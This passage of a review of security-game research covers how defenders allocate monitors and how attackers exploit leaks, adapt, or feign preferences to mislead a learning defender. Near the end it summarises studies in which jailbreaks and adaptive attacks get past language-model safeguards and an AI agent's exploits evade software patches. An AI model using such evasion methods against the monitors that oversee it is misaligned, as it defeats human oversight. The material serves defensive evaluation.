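| The same coverage, spread over all six pairs | 0 | −0.89 |
| A always, plus B (5/9), C (2/9) or D (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

In the second row, an attacker who sees a monitor at A can infer that C and D are open. If the defender spreads the same coverage over all six pairs, looking at A reveals less about the other targets. The last strategy works best against this leak because it keeps a monitor at A permanently, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there. However, the defender loses 0.33 by doing this even when nothing leaks.

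With a single monitor, the defender cannot rearrange the placements in this way. Suppose the attacker learns whether the target worth 6 in the earlier four-target example is monitored. The Stackelberg optimum always puts the monitor on one of the top two targets, so the attacker then knows exactly where it is, and the loss doubles to 7.5. The loss under uniform monitoring is also 7.5, because the attacker strikes the top target whatever he learns about the target worth 6. This small leak therefore eliminates the entire gain over uniform monitoring.

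Leaks also make the optimum harder to find. Coverage probabilities are no longer enough, because the defender also needs to know how often each pair of targets is monitored at the same time. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in the calculation becomes NP-hard even when monitors are interchangeable and can go anywhere, a case that is easy without leaks. The step stays easy if only a few targets can leak.

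A less demanding remedy is to keep the usual coverage and change how the placements are drawn. A common method, comb sampling, lays the coverage probabilities end to end along a line of length m. It picks a random point in the first unit of the line, then monitors the targets at that point and at every whole unit after it. This produces at most n + 1 different placements, so an attacker who learns whether one target is monitored can infer a lot about the others. Shuffling the targets before each draw keeps the coverage the same but produces far more placements. Another option is to calculate the most random mixture of placements that gives the required coverage.

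The researchers tested these methods on data from the Los Angeles airport system, simplified to one type of attacker and a zero-sum game, and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 monitors. A leak from one target sharply reduced the defender's payoff, especially when the attacker chose which target leaked. The optimal strategy for the leak cut the damage to about half its level under comb sampling in the simulated games, and to about 65% of that level on the airport data. Shuffling and the most random mixture came close to the optimum when any target could leak. Both ran in seconds, while computing the optimum took about three minutes per game.

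### What an intruder knows about a network

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers who have different knowledge. It uses *attack graphs*, which map the steps an intruder can take from one weakness in a system to the next. The defender places a fixed number of detectors, which never miss. The intruder is already inside, at a point she does not know, and tries to reach a valuable asset before she next returns to check. In the experiments, he completes n steps in time with probability (2/3)^n, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five.

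Kouam and Rass's observing attacker sees where the detectors are, and their blind attacker treats every placement as equally likely. A third attacker has beliefs that may be wrong and that the defender may have planted. Kouam and Rass call the observing case a Stackelberg game, but their defender does not randomise, so an attacker who knows her strategy also knows the placement. The observing attacker corresponds to the one in the last column of the table of losses.

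In a small network from the paper, the intruder can go through point B or point C, succeeding with probability 0.80 either way, or take a longer route through D and E and succeed with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. If the intruder can see where it is, he succeeds with probability 0.80 wherever she puts it. If she tosses a coin to choose between B and C and hides the result, his best chance falls to 0.40, even if he knows about the coin. If she chose uniformly among all four points, it would be 0.60. Kouam and Rass rule out randomising because administrators often find it difficult to carry out, but here the coin toss would halve the intruder's chance of success.

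They show instead how the defender can gain from deception. If she makes the attacker believe that B is slightly more likely to have the detector, he goes through C, where she has put it, and never succeeds. (In the paper, he takes the route he thinks is riskier, which appears to be a slip, but the argument works with B and C swapped.) They prove that a placement designed for the attacker's beliefs does at least as well, on average over those beliefs, as one designed for an attacker who sees everything. This guarantee no longer holds if he sees through the deception.

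In the tests on larger graphs, the attacker's knowledge mattered only where he had real alternative routes. In a graph of the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, most routes run through a few bottlenecks, so the optimal placements were the same for all three kinds of attacker. With five detectors placed optimally, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths. With random placement, he succeeded about twice as often as with optimal placement, and results varied widely between draws.

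Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application, has four largely separate lines of attack and no single bottleneck. The best placement of detectors depended on what the attacker knew. Five well-placed detectors reduced the attacker's chance of success to 9%, compared with 27.5% under the shortest-path rule, where the attacker mostly switched to a parallel route.

### Attackers who change course

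An attacker who starts out knowing only the probabilities can learn more as he goes. In the four-target example, suppose he can approach the top target and, if he sees a monitor there, leave unharmed for the target worth 6. He then gains 7.5 on average against the Stackelberg optimum, as much as if he had seen the placement from the start. If the monitor catches him half the time as he leaves, he gains 5.625. A defender who relies on randomising therefore needs to make reconnaissance risky as well as difficult.

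*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can switch between several chains of security controls, such as firewalls and password checks. To reach the asset, he must break every control in one chain, in order. Each failure at a control makes the next attempt less likely to work, until the control locks him out. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls, and the longer the attacker takes to succeed, the less success is worth to him.

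The delays can also stand for monitoring. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) point out that the mathematics is the same if each attempt risks a detection that ends the attack. An attempt at a control with monitoring effort ℓ then escapes detection with probability β = e^(−λℓ), where λ measures how effective the effort is. The attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching the asset undetected.

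An example from Ling and colleagues has two chains with one control each. The first attempt at the top control succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, after which the control locks. The bottom control allows one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker's best plan is to try the top control, switch to the bottom one if he fails, and return to the top if he fails again. If each attempt escapes detection 90% of the time, this plan succeeds with probability 0.86, compared with 0.82 if he tries only the top control.

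With many chains, there are far too many such plans to list. The attacker can find the best one by using the *Gittins index*, a score for each control that is now open to him. He always attacks the control with the highest score. If breaking the control would give him the asset and the next attempt succeeds with probability p, its score is

βp / (1 − β(1 − p))

An attempt's score is the certain payoff that would leave the attacker indifferent between giving up and making one more attempt. In the example, the scores for the attempts with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are about 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84. The score for a control earlier in a chain also accounts for what comes after it. Each score depends only on its own chain, so a computer can quickly calculate the attacker's exact best response and, from that, the defender's worst-case loss.

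Ling and colleagues prove that the best defence against a greedy attacker, who always makes the attempt that looks best one step ahead, can be arbitrarily bad against an attacker who plans optimally. They then tested both kinds of defence in 15 settings with three, five or eight chains. The optimal attacker's payoff against the defence designed for him was 38% to 83% of his payoff against the defence designed for a greedy attacker. In one setting with eight chains, the defender who planned for a greedy attacker expected to hold him to 0.16, but the optimal attacker got 0.70 against her defence. He got 0.39 against the defence designed for him. These figures measure the loss from misjudging the attacker, not the gain over uniform monitoring.

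Separate chains leave out routes that split and rejoin. Tan and colleagues extend the index to *series-parallel* graphs, built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. To show why shared steps matter, they give an attacker two options. Breaking control A always works, but it is so slow that he has only an 8.2% chance of escaping detection. Breaking control B also always works, and he can then choose among 20 quick controls, each of which allows one attempt with a 10% chance of success. The best plan goes through B and succeeds 17.7% of the time.

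An analyst who models this network as 21 separate chains would be assuming that the attacker must break B again for every quick control he tries. She would conclude that A is his best option and estimate the risk at 0.082, less than half the true figure.

In the experiments, the method calculated the indices in under 15 seconds for every network, while a standard solver failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes. The problem becomes NP-hard if some steps require the attacker to complete several branches instead of one. This gives the defender little protection, since the attacker may still find a good attack without finding the best one, but it makes her worst-case loss harder to calculate.

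### Defenders who learn from attacks

When attacks are frequent, the defender can learn from them what the attacker wants. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, design an algorithm in which the defender starts with no information about the attacker's payoffs and observes how he responds to different mixed strategies. The four-target example shows why this can work. If the defender splits her monitor evenly between the top two targets, he strikes the one worth 10. As she moves coverage towards that target, he switches to the other when its coverage falls to 0.375, and from this she can infer how he values one relative to the other.

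This method needs an attacker whose payoffs stay the same. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, allow a different type of attacker to appear each day, in any order. They measure the defender's regret against the best single mixed strategy for the same sequence of types, with each attacker responding to that strategy. This differs slightly from the earlier definition of regret, which held past attacks fixed.

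*Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives their bound on the average regret per round as proportional to

√(n² k log(nk) / T)

where n is the number of targets, k is the number of attacker types and T is the number of rounds, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. It then improves the bound to 2√(k/T), which does not depend on the number of targets. With eight targets and five types, bringing the average regret down to 0.1 would take 2,000 attacks under the improved bound. The original would require about 118,000, if its unstated constant is 1. Learning may be much faster than these worst-case figures suggest, but 2,000 attacks is a plausible number for fare dodging and an absurd one for airport terrorism.

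The improved method also needs a routine that finds the best commitment against a known mixture of attacker types, which is the NP-hard Bayesian problem described earlier. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) extends this work to several simultaneous attackers whose attacks vary in intensity. The defender sees only the results of the strategies she uses, and her total expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. Halving the corresponding bound on average regret therefore takes four times as many rounds.

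Attackers also adapt to the success or failure of their previous attacks. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of error-prone attackers for ignoring this adaptation.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can act as if he wanted something else. Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. Both get 0 from a failed attack. If he acts on his true payoffs, she learns to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. He then attacks A, and on average he gains 0.75 and she loses 0.25.

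If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him, the defender learns to cover each target half the time, which is uniform monitoring. He still attacks A, his gain doubles to 1.5, and her loss doubles to 0.5. He behaves exactly like an attacker who really does value the targets equally, so she cannot detect the deception from his behaviour. It has removed her entire gain over uniform monitoring.

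Gan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the attacker to steer the defender towards her *maximin strategy*, the cautious strategy described earlier, which gives her the highest payoff she can guarantee wherever he strikes. She could have calculated this strategy without learning anything about him. In a zero-sum game he has no reason to lie, because the maximin strategy is already optimal for her.

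Low regret does not protect the defender from this kind of deception. If the attacker always pretends to value A and B equally, uniform monitoring is the best fixed strategy against the type he appears to be. A defender who monitors uniformly then has no regret, but she loses twice as much as she would against an honest attacker.

The defender can respond by changing how she uses what she learns. Suppose that when the evidence favors equal coverage, she covers A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker who valued the targets equally would now strike B, so the impostor must also strike B or reveal that he is pretending. He gains about 0.5 there, which is less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

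But she cannot take a little coverage away from B in every case. If she did this to an honest attacker, he would also switch to B, and her loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76. Making an exception for equal coverage would not be enough either, because the impostor could pretend to value A very slightly more than B. Gan and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a *policy* as a Stackelberg game of its own, where a policy is a rule for responding to each apparent type of attacker. They give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy by their measure and a rougher method for when the possible types are unknown. Both clearly improved the defender's payoff in randomly generated games.

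The analysis assumes that the attacker keeps up its pretence indefinitely. In practice, the attacker might drop the pretence for one valuable attack, especially if it does not expect another chance.

Similar deception works in Stackelberg games generally. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can always calculate the best payoffs to fake, or come very close. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies the leader's problem when the follower may accept a worse result now to gain from the leader's mistakes later. It reduces this problem to learning from a short-sighted follower, using methods that tolerate errors in the follower's responses. Tolerating errors slows learning, so a defender has to weigh the risk of deception against the need to observe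 even more attacks.

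## Wrong estimates of targets and attackers

Unlike uniform monitoring, the best allocation depends on what the defender believes about the targets. If her beliefs are wrong enough, uniform monitoring does better. In the four-target example, she believes that the last target is worth 1 and never monitors it. Suppose it is actually worth 8, perhaps because a server she listed as a spare holds all the backups. An attacker who knows this will attack it, and she is certain to lose 8. Under uniform monitoring, he would still prefer the target worth 10, and her expected loss would be 7.5.

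The defender breaks even with uniform monitoring if the last target is really worth 7.5. If it is worth 3.75 or less, the mistake does not increase her loss, because the attacker does at least as well by attacking one of the top two targets. Between 3.75 and 7.5, she loses more than she needed to, but still less than under uniform monitoring.

Uniform monitoring can outperform the optimised allocation only if the optimised allocation covers the attacked target less than m/n of the time. If the second target were really worth 20 instead of 6, the defender would lose 12.5 with the optimised allocation and 15 with uniform monitoring, which covers that target even less. Before adopting an optimised schedule, a defender should therefore recheck her estimates for the targets she values least, which she has probably thought about least.

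However wrong the estimates are, the optimised allocation never loses more than n/(n − m) times as much as uniform monitoring, because no policy can lose more than the highest true value and uniform monitoring always loses 1 − m/n of it. With three monitors for 100 targets, that is at most about 3% more. Wrong estimates can increase the loss more, relative to uniform monitoring, when monitors are plentiful. With three monitors in the four-target example, the last target gets coverage of 0.375. If it is really worth 8, the defender loses 5, twice as much as under uniform monitoring.

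### Hedging against a wrong value

One simple hedge is to use the uniform policy on randomly chosen days and the optimised policy on the rest. If the defender uses the uniform policy 74% of the time, the top and bottom targets become equally attractive to the attacker, and she loses about 6.5, compared with about 5.1 under the best allocation for the correct values. But she also loses 6.5 if her original estimate was right, when she could have lost 3.75. The table compares this mixture with other hedges.

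| Allocation | Loss if the last target is worth 1 | Loss if it is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Optimised for a value of 1 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 74% uniform, 26% optimised | 6.52 | 6.52 |
| At least 10% coverage everywhere | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Minimax regret | 4.67 | 6.03 |
| Worst case over the range 1 to 8 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

All four hedges beat uniform monitoring in both columns, so doubt about one target's value is a good reason to adjust the optimised allocation rather than abandon it.

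A *minimum coverage* rule gives every target at least some monitoring and optimises the rest. If the estimates are right, a 10% minimum leaves the defender 0.75 worse off than no minimum, and a 6.25% minimum 0.47 worse off. The 6.25% minimum would be just enough to match uniform monitoring if the last target were worth 8. The rule protects against mistakes at any target, including those the defender never suspected, but it sacrifices more when there are many targets. With one monitor and 100 targets, a 1% minimum uses all the monitoring, so the policy becomes uniform.

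With *payoff intervals*, the defender states a range for each target's value and prepares for the worst case within it. In a zero-sum game where a caught attacker gets nothing, this means using the top of every range. Here she plans as if the last target were worth 8. If it is worth 1, this increases her expected loss by 1.36 compared with planning for the true value. Planning for 1 when the value is 8 would increase it by 2.89, so she does better to err on the high side if she considers both values plausible. Raising all the values by the same percentage does not change the allocation, which depends only on their proportions. If every target could be worth as much as 10, the method leads to uniform monitoring, which is the right policy for a defender who knows nothing about how her targets differ.

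In a general-sum game the defender may know her own stakes but not the attacker's. *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, by An, Kiekintveld and Jiang, describes a method for this case. It first calculates R, the highest payoff the attacker can be sure of getting at some target. He might choose any target that could give him more than R, so the defender maximises her lowest payoff across those targets. The method tests whether she can guarantee a given payoff with her budget, then raises or lowers that payoff until it finds the highest she can guarantee. This takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of targets.

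In one example with four targets, the defender loses 1, 4, 6 or 10 from a successful attack, and the attacker gains between 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 7, or 6 and 10, respectively. The defender has one monitor. If she treats the midpoints of the attacker's intervals as exact, her expected loss in the standard equilibrium is 3.68, but it could be as high as 4.22 if the attacker picks a different target. Planning with the full intervals limits her expected loss to 3.87. The intervals are so wide that this plan is the same as her maximin strategy.

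A defender using *minimax regret* compares each allocation with the best one she could have chosen had she known the true values, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. In the four-target example, this gives the last target coverage of 0.25, and she loses 0.92 more than necessary whether that target is worth 1 or 8. Sinha and colleagues list both minimax regret and worst-case planning as established approaches to uncertain payoffs. Minimax regret suits a defender who will have to justify her schedule after everybody knows which target mattered.

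A defender who can assign probabilities to the possible values can use the *Bayesian* model, with one attacker type for each value. Suppose she thinks that the last target is worth 8 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The original allocation gives her the lowest average loss when p is below 32%, and above 32% she should plan as if the value were 8. At p = 10%, her average loss is 4.2 with the original allocation, 5.1 with the interval plan and 7.5 with uniform monitoring. Uniform monitoring has a lower average loss than the original allocation only when p is above 88%, and a defender that sure of the higher value would correct her estimate.

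Bayesian planning loses the least on average when the probabilities are right, but it needs more estimates than the other methods, and these can be wrong too. It is also slow, although solvers have improved. An and colleagues report a solver that handled 50 attacker types, with 8.9 × 10^34 combinations of responses, in about 55 minutes. They also tested games in which each payoff followed a continuous probability distribution. Solving these games as if the payoffs were known exactly proved "very brittle". Sampling many possible attackers and optimising against the sample worked better, even when the optimisation was only approximate.

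### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker can also depart from the model by choosing badly, even if he knows all the coverage probabilities. The usual way to represent this is *quantal response*, in which he makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the probability that he attacks target i as

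q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_k e^(λU_k)

where U_i is his expected payoff from target i and λ measures how accurately he chooses. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect best response. An and colleagues give an estimate of 0.76 from experiments with human players. At that level, a target that pays one point more is about 2.1 times as likely to attract the attack. The figure depends on the size of a point, so a λ from a game played for small change says little about an attacker with other stakes.

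Against the optimal allocation in the four-target example, an attacker with λ = 0.76 strikes each of the top two targets 37% of the time, the third 21% and the last 5%. The defender loses 3.47 on average, compared with 7.11 under uniform monitoring. If she designed her allocation for this attacker, she would raise the top target's coverage from 0.625 to about 0.65 and lose 3.45, which is only 0.02 less. But she would lose 3.9 instead of 3.75 if he turned out to be perfectly rational. In a zero-sum game, his mistakes can only help her, so she gains little by predicting them.

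An attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender badly in a general-sum game. In the earlier game with three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, her best commitment covers each with probability 1/3 and earns 1 if he breaks the tie in her favor by picking C. A quantal attacker picks all three equally often, whatever his λ, so she earns 2/3. Lowering C's coverage by half a percentage point does not help either, because such a small difference hardly affects his choice.

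*Subjective-utility quantal response* drops the assumption that the attacker calculates expected payoffs at all. In the form that Sinha and colleagues give, the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to

e^(w_t c_t + a_t)

where c_t is its coverage, a_t is how attractive it is, and w_t is a negative number that measures how strongly coverage puts him off. The defender learns both constants from past attacks. If w_t is −10, for example, ten more percentage points of coverage reduce the target's weight by 63%. The model can capture an attacker who cares far more about the chance of being caught than his payoffs would justify, but it needs data.

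### COBRA

*COBRA* (Combined Observability and Bounded Rationality Assumption) protects the defender against the attacker's mistakes without predicting how often he makes each one. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) build it on the assumption that the attacker may choose any target within ε of his best payoff. The defender plans for whichever of these targets is worst for her. With ε = 0.1 in the three-target game, she has to make C better for him than A or B by 0.1 to ensure he attacks it. She covers A and B with probability 0.367 each and C with 0.267, and earns 0.8. That is 0.2 less than she could earn against a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in her favour, but without the margin she could earn as little as 1/3.

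COBRA allows for an attacker who mistakenly chooses a target worth up to ε less to him than his best one. In a zero-sum game this allowance changes nothing, because any such mistake is better for the defender than the attacker's best choice. If ε is more than twice the largest payoff, the attacker might choose any target, and COBRA gives the defender's maximin strategy.

COBRA's other idea is *anchoring*. Psychologists have found that people start by assuming that all the possibilities are equally likely and are slow to move away from this when they see evidence. Pita and colleagues model the coverage that the attacker perceives as

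x′ = α × (uniform coverage) + (1 − α) × (true coverage)

where α is 1 if he has seen nothing and 0 if he believes exactly what he has seen. Applied to the four-target example with α = 0.5, this lets the defender raise the top target's coverage to just under 0.81 before he thinks the second target is better. He strikes the top target, and she loses about 1.9, half the usual optimum. But if he sees the true coverage after all, he strikes the second target and she loses about 4.9. A defender who uses anchoring in this way is betting on his mistake, whereas the ε margin is insurance against one.

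### Experiments with people

To test COBRA, Pita and colleagues recruited 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California. Each student tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three pirates guarded three of them. Rewards for both students and pirates ranged from 1 to 10 points, and penalties from −1 to −10. Students began with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and ended with $13.09 on average. The experiment used four sets of payoffs and four levels of information, in which students saw either no past pirate placements, 5 placements, 20 placements, or the exact coverage probabilities. The researchers compared the standard equilibrium, three versions of COBRA, the maximin strategy and uniform coverage over 2,480 trials, with 40 choices for each combination.

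COBRA generally did best. With the first set of payoffs, when students saw the exact probabilities, the defender lost an average of 0.33 points using one version of COBRA and 2.19 using the standard equilibrium. With the first two sets combined, this version did significantly better than every other strategy, including uniform coverage, whenever students had some information. When students had no information, the version that set α to 1 did significantly better than uniform coverage with three of the four sets. That version placed its guards at the few doors that people choose when they assume equal coverage.

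The standard equilibrium's lead over uniform coverage was much less certain. In An and colleagues' summary of the experiments, it outperformed uniform coverage and roughly matched the maximin strategy. But Pita and colleagues warn that simple baselines may beat it in some cases when the attacker is human.

The researchers chose three of the four payoff sets so that small departures from the equilibrium would hurt the defender. The results therefore show that the equilibrium can be fragile, but they probably exaggerate how fragile it usually is. With the third set, where departures did the least harm of the three, the standard equilibrium significantly outperformed all the other strategies when students knew the exact probabilities. With the fourth set, which was zero-sum, COBRA had a significant advantage only when students had seen five placements.

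With the first two sets of payoffs, COBRA did better with α at 0.37 and 0.54 than at 0, even against students who knew the exact probabilities. In theory, 0 should have been best, because these students had no reason to assume equal coverage. People may still anchor on equal odds when they know the true odds, or the higher α may have helped for some other reason. In either case, the defender cannot set α solely from how much the attacker has seen.

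Yang and colleagues then compared COBRA with quantal response in a similar game with eight gates and three guards, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played. Players always saw the exact coverage. An and colleagues describe tests with seven sets of payoffs, in which players started with $8 and earned 10 cents a point. The strategy designed for a quantal attacker had a higher average payoff than both COBRA and the standard equilibrium in all seven sets. Its lead over each was statistically significant in three.

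Strategies based on *prospect theory* did surprisingly badly. In this psychological model, people overweight small probabilities and feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. A realistic account of how people judge risk does not necessarily predict which gate they will open. Yang and colleagues improved on quantal response in some games with a much cruder change, giving extra weight to the least guarded target.

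### Ties between targets

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Best Response* that planning for a quantal attacker protects the defender even if the real attacker makes mistakes of another kind. They model computer networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software flaws, and simulate all the attackers. The defender places one decoy on a machine chosen at random and gains if the attacker strikes it.

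The 16-machine network contains several copies of the same systems, so some targets are naturally tied. In the main version of the game, the standard equilibrium leaves five machines equally attractive to the attacker and gives the defender −76.92 if he breaks the tie in her favor. A quantal attacker splits his attacks evenly among the five, which lowers her payoff to about −77.45. A strategy designed for λ = 2 raises it to between −77.36 and −77.15 by using almost the same machines but adjusting their probabilities so that the split does less harm.

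This improvement is small compared with the gain over uniform placement, which gets −97.75. Ties matter far more under an older scoring of the same flaws. The standard equilibrium then has a predicted payoff of −63.1 but gets only about −80 against a quantal attacker, compared with −84.45 for uniform placement. The optimistic assumption about ties accounts for about 17 points of the equilibrium's predicted 21-point advantage over uniform placement. The strategy for λ = 2 gets −65.5 and keeps most of that advantage.

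Rahman and colleagues then varied both the λ that the defender assumed and the attacker's true λ. The quantal strategies beat the standard equilibrium in all 144 comparisons, although by as little as 0.03 points. The team also tested the strategy for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other rules. It scored higher than the equilibrium against 12, about the same against two and 0.12 to 0.24 points lower against four. Those four usually or always chose the single best response, as the equilibrium assumes, so the protection against other attackers came with only a small loss.

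The paper's main claim, an improvement of 46% to 175%, is hard to reconcile with these results. It comes from a separate test of 25 settings, including the standard ones. In the standard settings, the other results show an improvement of about 0.2 points on −77, or 0.25%. Even with the older scoring, the improvement would be about 18%. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs for each setting, which may explain part of the difference. They describe the absolute margins as modest and base their argument on consistency.

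### How closely to model the attacker

In a zero-sum game, a defender has little reason to model the attacker's mistakes, because the standard optimal strategy already limits her loss whatever he does. She should work on estimating the target values instead. When the two sides' stakes differ, whether she should predict the attacker's behavior or prepare for the worst case depends mainly on how many attacks she can learn from.

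An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, distinguish protecting infrastructure such as airports from protecting wildlife by how often attackers strike and how carefully they plan. Attacks on infrastructure are rare and carefully planned, so defenders have little data and attackers are less likely to make mistakes. Poachers return repeatedly, plan each trip less thoroughly and leave traces from which a defender can learn. But data on frequent attacks can still be poor. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that an early behavioural model of poachers in a Ugandan park was only partially successful, because rangers found few snares for the size of the park and could miss others. Gan and colleagues showed that attackers can also mislead a defender who learns from their behaviour.

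The maximin strategy prepares for every choice the attacker could make, which is too cautious in many games because it guards even against attacks on targets he has no wish to strike. In the student experiments, it did about as well as the standard equilibrium and usually worse than COBRA. A less cautious method, *MATCH*, allows for deviations from the attacker's best response and limits the defender's loss when they occur. The limit is tighter for small mistakes than for large ones, so the method does not need an exact probability for each mistake.

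An and colleagues report tests with human players on 100 sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better than quantal response on 42 and significantly worse on 6, with no clear difference on the other 52. In later experiments, subjective-utility quantal response could outperform MATCH once it had enough data. A defender with few past attacks to study should therefore start with a method like MATCH and a minimum coverage for every target. She can switch to a fitted model once it predicts new attacks well. Even then, a model fitted to the people in these experiments, who were playing for a few dollars, is a weak guide to an attacker who is risking prison.

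## How to run a fair comparison with uniform monitoring

A model can show how much an allocation should gain over uniform monitoring. To find out how much it gains in a particular system, a defender has to test both policies there, and it is easy to favour the new one by accident. A fair test has six steps:

1. Fix the budget in whatever unit is scarce, and give every policy the same amount.
2. Include uniform, value-proportional and fixed-priority monitoring as baselines.
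3. State what the attacker knows about each policy.
4. Let the attacker adapt afresh to each policy, with equal effort.
5. Score the attacks that he settles on in new runs.
6. Report the worst-case loss, the average loss and the cost.

### Budget and baselines

Monitoring may be limited by the number of targets that can be watched at once, the number of inspections, staff hours or money. Two policies with the same number of monitors can use different amounts of staff time or money, partly because of false alarms. Suppose that a shift in the four-target example takes 8 hours of staff time and a false alarm adds 10 more. False alarms occur on 40% of shifts at the busiest target, which is worth 10, and on 10% of shifts elsewhere. A shift then takes an average of 12 hours at the busiest target and 9 at any other.

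Uniform monitoring uses 9.75 staff hours per shift on average, while the best allocation uses 10.875 because its monitor spends more time at the top target. If staff hours are the real limit, the best allocation must also be limited to 9.75 hours, which raises its worst-case loss from 3.75 to 4.17 and reduces its gain over uniform monitoring from 3.75 to 3.33.

Patching software raises the same issue, since some flaws cost much more to fix than others. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) ranks flaws by expected financial loss divided by patching cost. Allowing every ranking rule the same number of patches would put this one at a disadvantage, because it favours cheap patches and could make more of them on the same budget.

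A fair comparison should include other baselines besides uniform monitoring, which is often easy to beat. In the four-target example, coverage in proportion to value gains 2.5 over uniform monitoring, out of a possible 3.75. An elaborate allocator that gained 2 would beat uniform monitoring but do worse than this rule, which anyone could work out on paper. The fixed-priority baseline, which always watches the most valuable targets, shows whether randomising helps.

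Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested a simple baseline for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests. They made each of 160 requests 50 times without any jailbreak, with the model set to give highly varied answers. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with about as many attempts. The two studies judged success slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 17 methods had scored below 60%.

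All the policies should use the same detectors and respond to alarms in the same way. If a new allocator comes with a better detector, the test should also include uniform monitoring with that detector. Lanier and colleagues similarly measured the contribution of each part of their method for choosing which payoffs to simulate. The model that predicts the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and the rule for choosing payoffs accounted for 38%.

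### The attacker's knowledge and effort

An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on what the attacker knows, so a report should say whether the attacker knew the coverage probabilities, the realised placement or neither. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 9.2% against a fixed defence when the attacker knew only how the defender ranked the message channels, and 58.3% when the attacker also knew which channels the defender was protecting. The attacker should have the same knowledge under every policy, unless one policy is easier to observe.

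The attacker should put equal effort into attacking each policy, which means the same number of practice runs, the same computing time and the same tools. He should also start from the same point each time. If he has already practised against uniform monitoring, perhaps because the defender used it for years, he will probably find its weaknesses sooner than those of a new allocation.

An attacker's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts he gets. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method could draw on 392 responses to each request, and the second got only one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. In a monitoring trial, the attacker should have as many attempts as he would in practice, which may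 be one if he loses his access when caught.

### Why recorded attacks mislead

Replaying old attacks takes less work than letting an attacker adapt to every policy, but past attackers were responding to the defence of the time. Well-informed attackers struck the target worth 10 if the defender monitored all four targets uniformly, and the one worth 6 if she always watched the target worth 10. The table shows, for each of four policies, the loss estimated from each set of records and the loss once the attacker adapts.

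| Policy | Replay of attacks made under uniform monitoring | Replay of attacks made under a fixed monitor | Attacker adapts to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Always watch the top target | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Proportional to value | 5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Optimal | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

With the first set of records, the fixed monitor looks perfect, because it is always at the target that the attackers used to strike. With the second set, it looks worse than uniform monitoring, although it is better. Replay can also make a policy look perfect when it is worse than uniform monitoring. For example, the fixed monitor is worse if the second target is also worth 10, but replay would still show no losses if all the recorded attacks were on the first target.

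The records may also leave out attacks that went unnoticed, and nobody can replay those. Suppose attackers split evenly between the top two targets while the defender uses the best allocation. Then 62.5% of the attacks she catches will be on the target worth 10, only because her monitor is there more often.

*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* studies this problem for defenders deciding which software flaws to patch first. Its costs are synthetic and uncalibrated, so it is weak evidence of how much the wrong choice would cost a real organisation.

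*P2Patch* (2026) gives an idea of how often a defence stops a known attack but not the next one. In its tests, an AI agent produced an input that triggered a flaw in a program, and a patch then blocked that input. The agent attacked the patched program again, and a new attack counted only if it triggered the same flaw when run. In 41% of runs, at least one patch that had blocked the original attack failed against a later one.

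Defences for language models have often failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

Recorded attacks are still worth running as a first check to rule out bad policies, because a policy that loses heavily to an old attack will lose at least as much to an attacker who can choose that attack or a better one. However, doing well against recorded attacks does not show that a policy is good.

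### What a search for attacks can prove

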